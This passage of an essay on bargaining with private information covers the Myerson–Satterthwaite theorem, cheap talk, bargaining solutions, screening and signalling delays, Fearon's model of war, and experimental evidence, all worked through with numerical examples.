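The proof starts from the seller's incentive to lie. A seller with a cost of 30 could report 31, get the same deals as a seller whose cost really is 31, and gain one unit more on every sale. To keep the first seller honest, the mechanism must make their average gain exceed the second seller's by at least the second seller's probability of making a sale. The reverse lie, reporting 30 when the cost is 31, sets an upper limit in the same way. So each one-unit drop in cost must raise the seller's average gain by roughly the probability of a sale.

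If every good deal goes through, a seller with cost *c* makes a sale with probability (100 − *c*)/100. Adding up the steps from a cost of 100 down to *c* gives the average gain that honesty requires:

(100 − *c*)²/200, plus whatever the seller with a cost of 100 gets.

A seller with a cost of 30 must therefore gain at least 24.5 on average. The halfway-price mechanism gave an honest seller with that cost only 12.25, so the seller could gain more by lying. By the same argument, a buyer with value *v* must gain at least *v*²/200 on average.

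Since participation is voluntary, the seller with a cost of 100 and the buyer with a value of 0 must each at least break even on average. The seller must then gain 16.67 on average over all possible costs, and the buyer must gain the same over all possible values. But the deals create only 16.67 on average, half of what the two parties need. An outsider would have to supply the other 16.67, so the subsidy in this example equals the whole expected surplus.

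An outside subsidy solves the problem. The buyer pays the cost that the seller reported, the seller receives the value that the buyer reported, and the outsider pays the difference. If the seller reports a cost of 30 and the buyer reports a value of 70, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 70, and the outsider pays 40. Each party's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that party pays or receives, so neither can gain by lying. Ausubel and colleagues base their version of the proof on this procedure.

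Without a subsidy, the mechanism must lose some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in the uniform example, whatever the rules, the deals that go through must have an average surplus of at least 50. If all good deals went through, the average would be 33. Dropping every deal with a surplus below 25 raises the average to 50 while losing the least total surplus, and the straight-line equilibrium of the sealed-bid game does exactly this. It captures 84 per cent of the possible surplus, and no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better.

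A broker can help only if they are willing to lose money. A broker who controls the trade and maximizes profit will arrange a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 50. This loses half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

Until recently, it was an open question how bad the best mechanism can be in other cases. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that it secures at least half of the possible gains if the cost and the value are independent, and that for some probabilities it secures no more than about half. Earlier work had placed this worst case between 32 and 74 per cent. They also point out that the best mechanism is often complex and depends on the exact probabilities. A fixed price avoids this drawback. They cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that fixed prices, possibly drawn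 at random, are the only voluntary and self-financing procedures in which honesty is best whatever the other party does.

### The theorem is about perfect reasoners

The deal fails even though neither party makes a mistake. Both know the probabilities, calculate without error and expect the other to do the same. The buyer who values the item at 60 is right to bid 48.33, and a cleverer buyer would bid the same. Bidding 55 would have saved the deal with the seller who asked 55, but the buyer could not know this, and a bid of 55 earns less on average.

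If anything, the parties miss deals because they reason too well about their own interests. If both told the truth, they would make every good deal. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, cite an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk before bargaining did better than the theorem's limit. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

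The theorem assumes that each party has correct expectations of the other's behaviour, but relaxing this assumption does not necessarily remove the impossibility. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the result to a class of models that drop the assumption.

Greater capability could still help by changing the conditions, for instance if it let a buyer estimate the seller's cost from the seller's accounts.

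### Conditions under which every good deal goes through

If the parties sign up before they learn their own cost or value, they can fund the subsidised procedure themselves with a fee of 8.33 each. Each expects to gain 16.67 from the procedure, or 8.33 after the fee. That is half of the entire surplus and more than the 7.03 each expects from sealed offers. Once they learn their cost or value, however, a seller with a cost above 59 or a buyer with a value below 41 expects to lose by going ahead, so the scheme works only if neither can back out. It is a version of one by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that Myerson and Satterthwaite mention, and it shows that much of the difficulty arises because the parties already know their own cost or value when they start to bargain.

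Efficient trade is also possible when the parties are certain that a surplus exists. If the cost is between 0 and 40 and the value is between 60 and 100, a fixed price of 50 suits every possible pair. The parties could still disagree over whether to fix the price at 45 or 55, but private information no longer forces them to lose deals. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficiency is also possible when the parties are uncertain only about each other's patience, because they can trade at once at a price between their known valuations.

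Overlapping ranges of cost and value also don't prevent efficient trade if the ranges have wide enough gaps. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces a sale only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, the one case where a sale benefits both. If every number in between has even a small chance of occurring, the impossibility result applies again.

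Two parties who both know that a trade would benefit them may still fail to trade if the seller knows something that affects the item's worth to the buyer. The economist George Akerlof's well-known example is a used car. Suppose a car is worth *s* to its owner and 1.5 × *s* to the buyer, where *s* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and only the owner knows it. The car is always worth more to the buyer, so both know that a trade could benefit them. But at any price *p* up to 100, only owners with *s* below *p* will sell. Their cars are worth 0.5*p* to them on average and 0.75*p* to the buyer, so the buyer loses money on average at every price. Ausubel and colleagues report that no mechanism produces any trade here unless the car is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the owner.

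#### Shared ownership

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied parties who already own the item together. In the simplest case, two partners want to end a partnership by having one buy the other out, and each knows only what the whole business is worth to them. If their valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, they can always transfer the business to the one who values it more, without a subsidy, as long as neither owns more than 79 per cent.

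A partner with a half share does not know in advance whether they will buy or sell. Exaggerating the value of the business helps a seller and hurts a buyer, so the temptation to overstate it works against the temptation to understate it. The two cancel out for a partner who expects to buy as much as they sell. That partner has the least to gain from the procedure and needs no payment to be honest.

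Cramton and colleagues propose that two equal partners each submit a bid, with the higher bidder getting the whole business and paying the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, a partner with valuation *v* bids *v*²/200. If the valuations are 60 and 20, the bids are 18 and 2, so the first partner pays 16 for a half that is worth 30 to them and was worth 10 to the other. One partner can still end up much worse off. If the valuations are 60 and 59, the second partner gives up a half worth 29.50 to them for about 0.60. But whatever their valuation, each partner gains on average.

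If one person owns the whole asset, no procedure can guarantee that every beneficial trade happens, however many potential buyers there are. Cramton and colleagues applied this result to a US Federal Communications Commission plan to hand out mobile-phone licences by lottery. The lottery creates a sole owner, so some beneficial resales will fail even if the winner is allowed to resell. The applicants would do better to own the licence jointly and then bid for it among themselves. Initial ownership therefore matters when information is private, whereas the economist Ronald Coase argued that it should not matter with full information and costless bargaining.

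#### Correlated numbers and crowded markets

The theorem also assumes that the parties' numbers are independent. McAfee and Reny (1992) argue in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* that people benefit from private information in such models only because of this assumption, and they give conditions under which two-person bargaining with correlated information has an efficient solution.

A mechanism can use one party's report to check the other's. Suppose the same market conditions affect both parties, so a high-cost seller sees an 80 per cent chance that the buyer's value is high, while a low-cost seller sees a 20 per cent chance. The mechanism can attach a bet to any report of a high cost: the seller wins 10 if the buyer reports a high value and loses 40 if not. A high-cost seller breaks even on average, but a low-cost seller who lies loses 30 on average, which may be enough to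 deter the lie.

Such bets depend on the exact odds and can be large, so they work best for parties who are indifferent to risk and agree about the probabilities. Correlation also does not always help. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2024), in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, looked for guarantees that hold for all possible correlations, measuring an outcome by how much the item is worth to whoever ends up with it. A mechanism that does not use chance cannot guarantee more than about 74 per cent of the best possible result. If honesty must also be each party's best choice whatever the other does, the mechanism cannot guarantee any positive fraction.

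Having many traders helps more reliably. In a market with many buyers and sellers, one person's offer rarely sets the price, so a trader who shades an offer gains little and risks losing the deal. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result by Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams that, with *m* traders on each side, the amount of shading falls in proportion to 1/*m* and the lost gains in proportion to 1/*m*². In the uniform case, six traders on each side are enough to realise 99.31 per cent of the gains.

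*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an auction by Preston McAfee in which traders always do best by bidding honestly. The auctioneer works out how many trades would be efficient, leaves out the least valuable one if necessary, and uses the excluded traders' offers to set prices for everyone else. The market loses at most one trade, between two people who had little to gain from it. But with a single buyer and a single seller, that trade is the only one. The parties to a merger, a border treaty or a divorce don't have many alternative partners, so the theorem fully applies to them.

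The assumption of risk neutrality also matters. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds that fully efficient mechanisms can exist for one buyer and one seller when risk aversion or wealth affects what they will pay.

### Talk that nobody can check

Real bargainers talk as well as submit numbers. Most of what they say has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Game theorists call this cheap talk.

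Farrell and Rabin explain when such talk is credible. Suppose an employer wants to give able applicants a demanding job and less able ones an easy job, and applicants know their own ability. If able applicants would be bored in the easy job and less able ones would be overwhelmed by the demanding one, neither has a reason to lie, and the employer can believe them. If both prefer the demanding job, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from an applicant's claim to be able. Talk can therefore carry information to the extent that the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. In bargaining over a price, a buyer wants the seller to think that she places a low value on the good, whether or not she does.

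Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that unverifiable claims can still affect a negotiation. Suppose each party says whether it is keen to trade, and they go on to make sealed offers only if at least one of them says yes. A buyer who claims to be keen keeps the negotiation going but can expect to pay more. This is worthwhile for a buyer with a high value, who has a lot to lose if the talks end, but not for a buyer with a low value, so the claim is informative.

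If the parties talk before making sealed offers, they are still playing a bargaining game, so the theorem still applies. In the uniform example, talking cannot raise the average gain above 84 per cent of the possible gains. It can change which pairs make a deal, and it might help parties who would otherwise play one of the bad equilibria.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that with one item and one buyer, cheap talk before the seller posts a price cannot benefit either party. In one of their examples, the buyer values the item at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 per cent. The seller's cost is $40 or $0, with probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. Without talk, the seller always charges $50, so buyers who value the item at $10 never get it, even when the seller's cost is $0.

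The buyer could propose a code in which "A" means the value is $100 or $10 and "B" means it is $50. A seller with a cost of $40 would charge $100 after hearing "A", and a seller with a cost of $0 would charge $10. Either would charge $50 after hearing "B". If the buyer follows the code, every mutually beneficial deal goes through, the seller's average profit rises from $11.90 to $15.60, and the buyer's average gain rises from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and $24 on average by saying "A". The seller can foresee this and will ignore the message.

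Cheap talk becomes useful once the parties have more than a price to discuss. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give the example of a dealer with one car, red or blue, that cost $30. Half of all buyers will pay $40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest will pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. If the buyer names a favourite before learning the car's colour, a dealer whose car matches will charge $40 instead of $46, because the lower price now attracts both kinds of buyer. No buyer gains by naming the wrong colour. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2. Several goods, several units of one good, or repeated dealings can have a similar effect.

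Talk does not remove the problem of equilibrium selection, however. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. People who share a language rarely behave like that, but rationality alone does not rule it out. By contrast, in the model of *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021), each side can verify the other's statements, and the parties keep disclosing information until trade is efficient.

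### Bargaining solutions for private information

Since perfect efficiency is usually out of reach, theorists have also studied which of the attainable outcomes the parties should choose. Nash's rule selects an outcome for parties who know everything about each other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended it to private information in 1972, and Roger Myerson proposed a different extension in 1984.

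In a simple example, a seller's cost is 0, and both parties know this. The buyer's value is 40 or 100 with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller also knew the value, Nash's rule would split the surplus equally, at a price of 20 or 50. With private information, this split is not possible, because a buyer with a value of 100 would claim that it was 40 to get the lower price.

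Harsanyi and Selten treat each type almost as a separate party. Their rule raises each type's gain to the power of that type's probability, multiplies the results, and picks the equilibrium outcome with the largest product. Here the product is the seller's gain times the square roots of the two buyer types' gains. Among all incentive-compatible outcomes, the product is largest when the seller and buyer always trade at a price of 25.

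Myerson instead set out conditions that a fair mechanism should meet, as Nash had done. One of them concerns a coin toss that decides which party may dictate the terms. If the result of this lottery is such that no other incentive-compatible mechanism would be better for some types and worse for none, then it counts as a solution. In the example, a seller who wins the toss would charge 100 and sell half of the time, which yields 50 on average, whereas charging 40 yields only 40. A buyer who wins the toss would pay 0. The lottery passes the test, so Myerson's solution gives each type its average gain from the toss:

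| Solution | Seller | Buyer with value 40 | Buyer with value 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi and Selten | 25 | 15 | 75 |
| Myerson | 25 | 20 | 50 |

The seller does equally well under Myerson's solution and Harsanyi and Selten's. Myerson's solution wastes some of the surplus, because a buyer with a value of 40 gets nothing when the seller wins the toss. But avoiding this waste would leave at least one type worse off, and Harsanyi and Selten's outcome is worse for the buyer with a value of 40. A buyer who knows their value is 40 would therefore vote for Myerson's solution, and one who knows it is 100 would vote for Harsanyi and Selten's, so even the vote would give away information.

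As with full information, two independent parties can't simply rely on either rule, because each benefits from following it only if the other does too. Suppose the seller follows Myerson's rule, wins the coin toss, and demands 100. A buyer who values the item at 100 but follows Harsanyi and Selten's rule expects a price of 25 and refuses. They lose a surplus of 100, even though both are following principled extensions of Nash's rule.

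Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who must choose a compromise without communicating or knowing each other's values. He argues that a Nash solution could serve as a focal point, since plausible conditions support it. That is a reasonable guess about what other agents will find natural, but the agents can coordinate this way only if the guess is correct. His model also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, and he considers relaxing this assumption important future work.

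The prior matters even if the parties agree on the rule. Suppose the seller and the buyer both follow Harsanyi and Selten's rule. The seller thinks the item is equally likely to be worth 40 or 100 to the buyer, but the buyer believes the seller gives 100 a chance of only 40 per cent. The seller then arrives at a price of 25 and the buyer at 23.7. If each makes their price a final offer, they do not trade, whichever value the buyer has.

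## Why do rational parties delay, strike or fight before they settle?

In the sealed-offer game, a buyer and a seller could learn from their failed offers that a good deal existed, but they still had to walk away. Most bargainers can make another offer. This lets them reach some deals they would otherwise miss, but it also gives each party a reason to hold out in the hope of better terms. Part of the surplus is then lost in a strike, a lawsuit or a war that ends on terms the parties could have accepted at the start.

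### Sorting buyers with a falling price

An item costs its seller nothing and is worth either 3 or 1 to the buyer, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which. The seller names a price in each round until the buyer accepts, and each round of delay halves the value of a deal to both. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) use these numbers in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* for a monopolist with many customers, and point out that the same analysis covers a seller facing one buyer of unknown type.

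In equilibrium, the seller asks 2 and, if refused, 1. A buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by accepting the price of 2. Waiting a round would bring a gain of 2, worth 1 now, so this buyer has no reason to wait. A buyer who values it at 1 refuses and buys in the next round. Economists call this screening. The uninformed party makes a series of offers, and the other party's responses separate the types.

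The seller gains 1.25 on average, compared with 1 from asking 1 at the start. But a buyer with a value of 1 gets the item a round late, so the pair realises only 1.75 of the possible 2 on average. The seller would earn more, 1.5 on average, by asking 3 and never lowering the price, but this plan is not credible unless the seller can commit to it. After a refusal, holding out for 3 would earn nothing from a buyer with a value of 1, so the seller would be tempted to cut the price, and a buyer with a value of 3 would wait for the cut.

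The seller learns from a refusal only because waiting costs more for a buyer who values the good more. At a price of 1, a buyer with a value of 3 loses 1 by waiting another round, while a buyer with a value of 1 loses nothing. If waiting were free, both would refuse a price of 2, and the seller would learn nothing. The same happens if waiting costs every buyer the same amount. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Perry in which each round costs a party a fixed sum, whatever its value or cost. The party with the lower cost of bargaining names its most profitable price, and the other accepts it or leaves. They trade at once or not at all, even if a deal would benefit both.

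### Waiting as proof

The informed party can also use delay to reveal its type, which is called signalling. In a model by Admati and Perry, the parties take turns making offers, and whoever refuses an offer decides how long to stay out of contact. Suppose the rounds are so short that a delay of one round makes almost no difference to either party. If the seller knew the buyer's value, Rubinstein's procedure would lead to a price of about 1.5 when the value is 3 and about 0.5 when it is 1.

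If the seller thinks the buyer is likely enough to have a value of 3, the seller opens at 1.5. A buyer with a value of 3 accepts. A buyer with a value of 1 breaks off contact and returns much later with an offer of 0.5, which the seller accepts. The delay must be long enough to reduce the value of a deal to 60 per cent of what it was at the start. A buyer with a value of 3 who waited as long would then gain 60 per cent of 2.5, or 1.5, the same as from accepting the first offer. If each day of delay takes 1 per cent off the value of a deal, the buyer with a value of 1 must stay away for 51 days.

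As soon as the buyer breaks off contact, the seller knows the buyer's value is 1, and both would prefer to sign at 0.5 immediately. But if the seller could still reach the buyer, a buyer with a value of 3 would break off contact too. The signal therefore works only if the buyer can commit to staying out of contact, which few real bargainers can do.

Both models apply to strikes. A firm knows how much it can afford to pay, and the union does not. Under screening, the union lowers its demand as the strike goes on, so a prosperous firm settles early at a high wage and a struggling firm holds out for a lower one. Under signalling, the firm waits until a low offer is believable. Ausubel and colleagues cite a documentary about the 1984 talks at General Motors' Canadian company, in which a union leader says that a month on strike might make it believable that the firm had no more to offer, but five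 days would not. Screening tends to favour the firm, while signalling leads to a roughly even split. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares both models with actual strikes, along with a third in which each side tries to outlast the other. Ausubel and colleagues find the third model less suitable for wages, because it ends with one side taking everything, whereas most wage disputes end in compromise.

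### When fast offers remove the delay

A seller who screens buyers by lowering the price competes with their own future offers. Suppose the rounds come faster, so that waiting a round takes only 1 per cent off the value of a deal instead of half. A buyer with a value of 3 can now get 1.98 by waiting for the price of 1, so will pay at most 1.02 in the first round. The seller's average gain falls from 1.25 to about 1.005. There are still only two rounds, so the delay shrinks to nothing as the rounds get shorter.

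Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist who sells a durable good and can change the price often will be unable to keep the price high. Gul and colleagues illustrate this with a supplier of mineral water who pumps at no cost and names prices in quick succession. The supplier cannot work down from a high price and charge all customers what the water is worth to them, because the customers know that the lowest price is only moments away and wait for it. Gul and colleagues proved that as offers become more frequent, the first price approaches the lowest value that any buyer might have, and the deal comes almost at once.

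Consider a buyer with private information and a seller who makes all the offers, where both are equally impatient. If even the lowest-value buyer values the item at more than its cost, both parties know a surplus exists. In that case, given a technical condition on how buyers' values are spread near the lowest one, there is almost always only one equilibrium, and the maximum number of rounds does not depend on how quickly the offers come.

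If the buyer makes all the offers, the buyer offers the seller's cost and the seller accepts at once. Even so, Ausubel and colleagues report that when the buyer's value is either high or low, taking turns usually takes longer than letting the seller make every offer. A buyer who makes a serious offer reveals a high value, which the seller can exploit. Both types of buyer therefore make token offers until the seller is convinced that the value is low, and only the seller's offers separate the two types. Here, too, the delay vanishes as the rounds get shorter.

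Ausubel and colleagues regard this result as awkward for explaining real disputes, which last weeks or years although the parties could exchange offers daily. They mention Hart's explanation that a strike may cost a firm little until its inventories run out and a great deal afterwards, so bargaining can drag on while the inventories last.

Another explanation is that the seller's information also matters to the buyer, as with a used car. Suppose a bad car is worth 0 to its owner and 20 to the buyer, and a good one is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to the buyer. Both are equally likely, and the buyer makes all the offers. A sale would always create a gain of 20, but a car of unknown quality is worth only 60 to the buyer on average, less than the 80 that the owner of a good car would need to sell.

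According to a result by Deneckere and Liang, reported by Ausubel and colleagues, rapid offers do not solve this problem. In this example, two thirds of the owners of bad cars sell at once for 5. Everyone else waits to sell for 80, and the wait destroys fifteen sixteenths of the value of a deal. If a deal lost 1 per cent of its value each day, the wait would last about nine months. By then, three quarters of the remaining cars are good, and an average one is worth exactly 80 to the buyer. An owner of a bad car does equally well by taking 5 at once or waiting for 80, and any shorter wait would tempt more of them to hold out.

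### When no gain is certain

The parties often do not know whether a deal is possible. Suppose the item costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the surplus may be close to zero. A seller who could commit to a single price would ask 50 and gain 25 on average. If the seller can instead change the price every week and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, there is an equilibrium with an opening price of 4.20, or 1.63 if the price can change daily. In both cases, the seller's average gain is half the opening price.

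This equilibrium is stationary, meaning that whether a buyer accepts a price depends only on that price and not on earlier ones. Stationarity follows from the other conditions when a gain from trade is certain, but otherwise Gul and colleagues have to assume it. Without that assumption, there are many equilibria. In one kind, the seller opens near 50 and then lowers the price extremely slowly. If the seller ever cuts the price faster, buyers conclude that it will soon be close to zero, and they wait. The seller would lose so much from this that it keeps to the slow path. The seller gains almost 25 on average, and buyers with low values wait a very long time.

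Ausubel and Deneckere proved that, when offers are frequent enough, equilibria of this game can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives the buyer no reason to lie and leaves neither party worse off than without a deal. Gul and colleagues found that even stationarity does not always narrow the choice to a single equilibrium, and they doubted that players' expectations would reliably settle on one. *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025) identifies a further limit of Coase's argument, which relies on each buyer having a single efficient outcome, immediate trade. The paper studies monopolies in which several outcomes are efficient.

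If both parties have private information, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to repeated offers, because delay reduces a deal's value just as a lower probability of agreement does. In the uniform example, some equilibria of the repeated game come close to the theorem's limit of 84 per cent, even if only one party makes offers.

When both parties are uncertain about each other's value, faster offers can destroy nearly all the gains from trade. In models by Cramton and by Cho, a seller reveals their cost during the bargaining, and the price then falls as Coase predicted. A seller with the lowest cost would earn almost nothing after revealing it, and would rather pretend to have a higher cost. Pretending is unattractive only if sellers with higher costs wait a very long time before they make a serious offer. As the time between offers shrinks, the probability of any trade falls to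 zero. When only one party's value is uncertain and trade is sure to produce a gain, faster offers instead remove nearly all the loss.

### What an unexpected offer means

There are so many equilibria partly because game theory does not determine what a party should believe after an offer that has zero probability in equilibrium. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, would require dividing zero by zero after such an offer, so any belief is allowed.

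Suppose again that the buyer's value is 3 or 1, and that the parties take turns making offers in short rounds, with the buyer going first. In one equilibrium, both types of buyer offer 0.9 and the seller accepts. If the buyer offered less, the seller would conclude that the value is 3 and hold out for about 1.5. Neither type therefore wants to offer less, and the seller's belief is never tested. The same threat supports a price of 0.8. Neither price would hold in equilibrium if the seller instead took a low offer as a sign of a low value.

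Theorists have tried to rule out implausible beliefs. Ausubel and Deneckere require the seller to attribute an unexpected offer to the low-value buyer unless the high-value buyer could have had a reason to make it. In the two-value game, this almost always leaves a single equilibrium. But Ausubel and colleagues note that other reasonable restrictions lead to different predictions, and that one leaves no equilibrium when the parties are patient. Two rational parties could therefore each use a sensible rule for interpreting unexpected offers and still misread each other.

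### Fighting over what a settlement could divide

War presents the same puzzle as a strike, with larger losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that know war is costly do not agree in advance on a settlement both would prefer to fighting. He found two main answers. States may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

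Suppose A and B dispute something that is worth 1 to each of them and can be divided in any way. A wins a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War costs A *c*_A and B *c*_B, so A expects *p* − *c*_A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*_B. If neither party likes risk for its own sake, any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B is better for both than war. This range always exists because its width is *c*_A + *c*_B, the total cost of war.

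Now let each side win with probability 0.5, and let war cost A 0.1. B's cost is 0.05 with probability 0.25, and otherwise 0.3. Only B knows which. A tough B, with the low cost, expects 0.45 from war, while a weak B expects 0.20. A makes one final offer:

| A offers B | Tough B (25%) | Weak B (75%) | A's average | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | accepts; A gets 0.55 | accepts; A gets 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
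| 0.20 | fights; A gets 0.40 | accepts; A gets 0.80 | 0.70 | 25% |

A does better by offering 0.20 and accepting a 25 per cent chance of war. If war comes, both sides would have done better with any settlement giving B between 0.45 and 0.60, and A knew from the start that such settlements existed. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own costs of war are low enough. He adds that this can happen even when the two sides agree completely about who would win, as they do here.

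B could try to prevent the war by announcing that it is tough. If A believed this and offered 0.45, a weak B would make the same announcement and gain 0.25. A tough B would gain nothing, because it expects 0.45 from fighting anyway. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still offers 0.20. Fearon proves this for any number of types and any set of possible statements, provided that A does not choose its demand at random. Talk could help in Farrell and Gibbons's model because a keen buyer had a reason to say so and keep the negotiation alive, but here every type of B wants A to think that it is tough.

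#### Signals that risk the war they are meant to prevent

An action can be more convincing than words if a weak B would not copy it, but being costly is not enough to ensure that. Suppose that whenever A knows B's cost, the two split the savings from avoiding war equally. A tough B then gets 0.525 and a weak B gets 0.40. If A mistook a tough B for a weak one, B would refuse 0.40 and fight for 0.45, so being believed is worth 0.075 to it. A weak B would gain 0.125 from being mistaken for a tough one. To deter a weak B from copying it, a tough B would therefore have to burn at least 0.125, which is more than the 0.075 it would gain from being believed.

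A risk of war, however, is worse for a weak B than for a tough one. Suppose B mobilises its army in a way that leads to war 40 per cent of the time. A weak B would get 0.395 on average by mobilising, which is less than the 0.40 it can get without mobilising. A tough B would get 0.495, which is better than fighting for certain. So only a tough B mobilises, and A believes it, but they still fight in 40 per cent of those cases. Fearon lists troop mobilisations, arms purchases, alliances and public promises among the methods states use to signal toughness, and warns that such signals can raise the overall risk of war.

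Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans knew that Russia would make such threats whether or not it meant them. The German chancellor concealed how strongly he supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon suggests, Britain may not have seen the need for a firm warning until it was hard for anyone to back down.

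Fearon is more cautious about private information on military strength. If such information often mattered, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that their own chances of victory are worse than they had thought. He knows of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He thinks that differences in how well analysts handle a complicated question may explain more of the disagreements about strength than private information does. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. In the example, A offers 0.20 whichever B it faces, so whether they fight depends only on which B chance has given it.

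### Better estimates, same reason to bluff

If A were more intelligent, it could infer more from the same evidence, such as B's budget, troop movements and past behaviour. Suppose A's analysts can tell a tough B from a weak one with 90 per cent accuracy. When they report that B is tough, they are right 75 per cent of the time. A prefers the safe offer of 0.45 once the probability that B is tough exceeds 62.5 per cent, so it makes that offer after such a report. War then breaks out only if B is tough and the analysts mistake it for weak, so the risk of war falls from 25 to 2.5 per cent.

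If the analysts were only 80 per cent accurate, a report that B is tough would be right 57 per cent of the time. A would ignore it and offer 0.20 as before, so the risk of war would stay at 25 per cent. Better estimates can also create a risk where there was none. If the probability that B is tough is 70 per cent, an A without analysts makes the safe offer and there is no war. With analysts who are 90 per cent accurate, A risks the low offer whenever they report that B is weak, and war follows 7 per cent of the time. A is still better off on average because it uses the information to get a larger share, and avoiding war is only one of its aims.

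A weak B gains 0.25 by passing for tough, however well it reasons, so a more capable B will put more effort into hiding the evidence that A's analysts rely on. A's estimates will improve only if its analysts get better at finding that evidence faster than B gets better at hiding it.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how war can occur when only one side is well informed. Japan had far better intelligence than Russia, and its leaders had an accurate picture of both armies. They put their chances at even if they attacked immediately, while the Russians were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe a statement about the quality of Japan's forces, and Japan could have lost the advantage of striking first if it had explained convincingly how it planned to win.

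## How well do people bargain when each side hides something?

The models of shaded offers, screening and signalling assume that each party calculates without error and cares only about its own gain. Real people make mistakes, and some are honest or generous, so they could lose either more or less than the models predict.

Laboratory experiments can directly measure the loss from failed deals. Experimenters assign each buyer a value and each seller a cost, pay them according to the price they agree on, and so know which failed deals would have helped both sides. But the sums are small. Real negotiations have higher stakes, but nobody records the most a buyer would have paid, so researchers have to infer it from the offers.

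### Sealed offers, with and without talk

In Radner and Schotter's eight experiments on the sealed-bid game, reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large share of the possible gains, even though the game has equilibria in which nobody trades. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), the offers that individual buyers and sellers made over 50 rounds also agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's straight-line equilibrium. People therefore seem to settle on one of the better equilibria without any theory to guide them, but they still miss the mutually beneficial deals that are lost in that equilibrium.

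People shade their offers partly out of habit. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes subjects who kept shading their offers even when the rules made honesty their best choice whatever the other party did.

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let subjects talk before they submitted sealed offers. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) reports that subjects missed 46 per cent of the deals that would have created a surplus, but 15 per cent when they could communicate. Pairs who could not communicate did about as well as the straight-line equilibrium, which misses 44 per cent, and pairs who talked did far better than the theorem's limit.

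Valley and colleagues found that talk worked especially well face to face, and that it worked because the parties used it to agree on a single price that reflected both the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The seller with a cost of 45 and the buyer with a value of 60 failed to trade when they asked 55 and bid 48.33. If they tell each other the truth, both can write down 52.50. Either could still gain by lying to an honest partner, but many subjects evidently did not take full advantage of this.

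In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran shows that communication can help even if only some players are honest. His model adds a small proportion of players who always reveal their valuations and say they are keen to trade. The other players use communication to signal a tougher position. This mixture is enough to reconcile the theory with the experiments.

On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting buyers and sellers attach messages to their price offers on the desktop version, but not in the mobile app. This allowed a test outside the laboratory, and Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two versions in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*. Freyberger and Larsen report that the probability of a sale rose once people could write to each other.

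### When only one side knows the size of the pie

In a wage negotiation, the firm often knows how much there is to share and the union does not. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, recreated this with pairs who bargained over a sum of money. One player knew its size, and the other knew only the probability of each possible size. If they did not agree, which the experimenters called a strike, both got nothing.

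Suppose the pie is $2 or $10 with equal probability. An uninformed player who wants a deal in both cases can ask for at most $2. Holding out for a share of the larger pie risks a strike when the pie is small, but it can make sense because the player could get up to $10 half of the time, or up to $5 on average. If the smaller pie were $6, holding out would not make sense, because a certain $6 is better than a half chance of $10. In general, strikes can be part of an efficient arrangement only if the smaller pie is less than the larger pie multiplied by the larger pie's probability.

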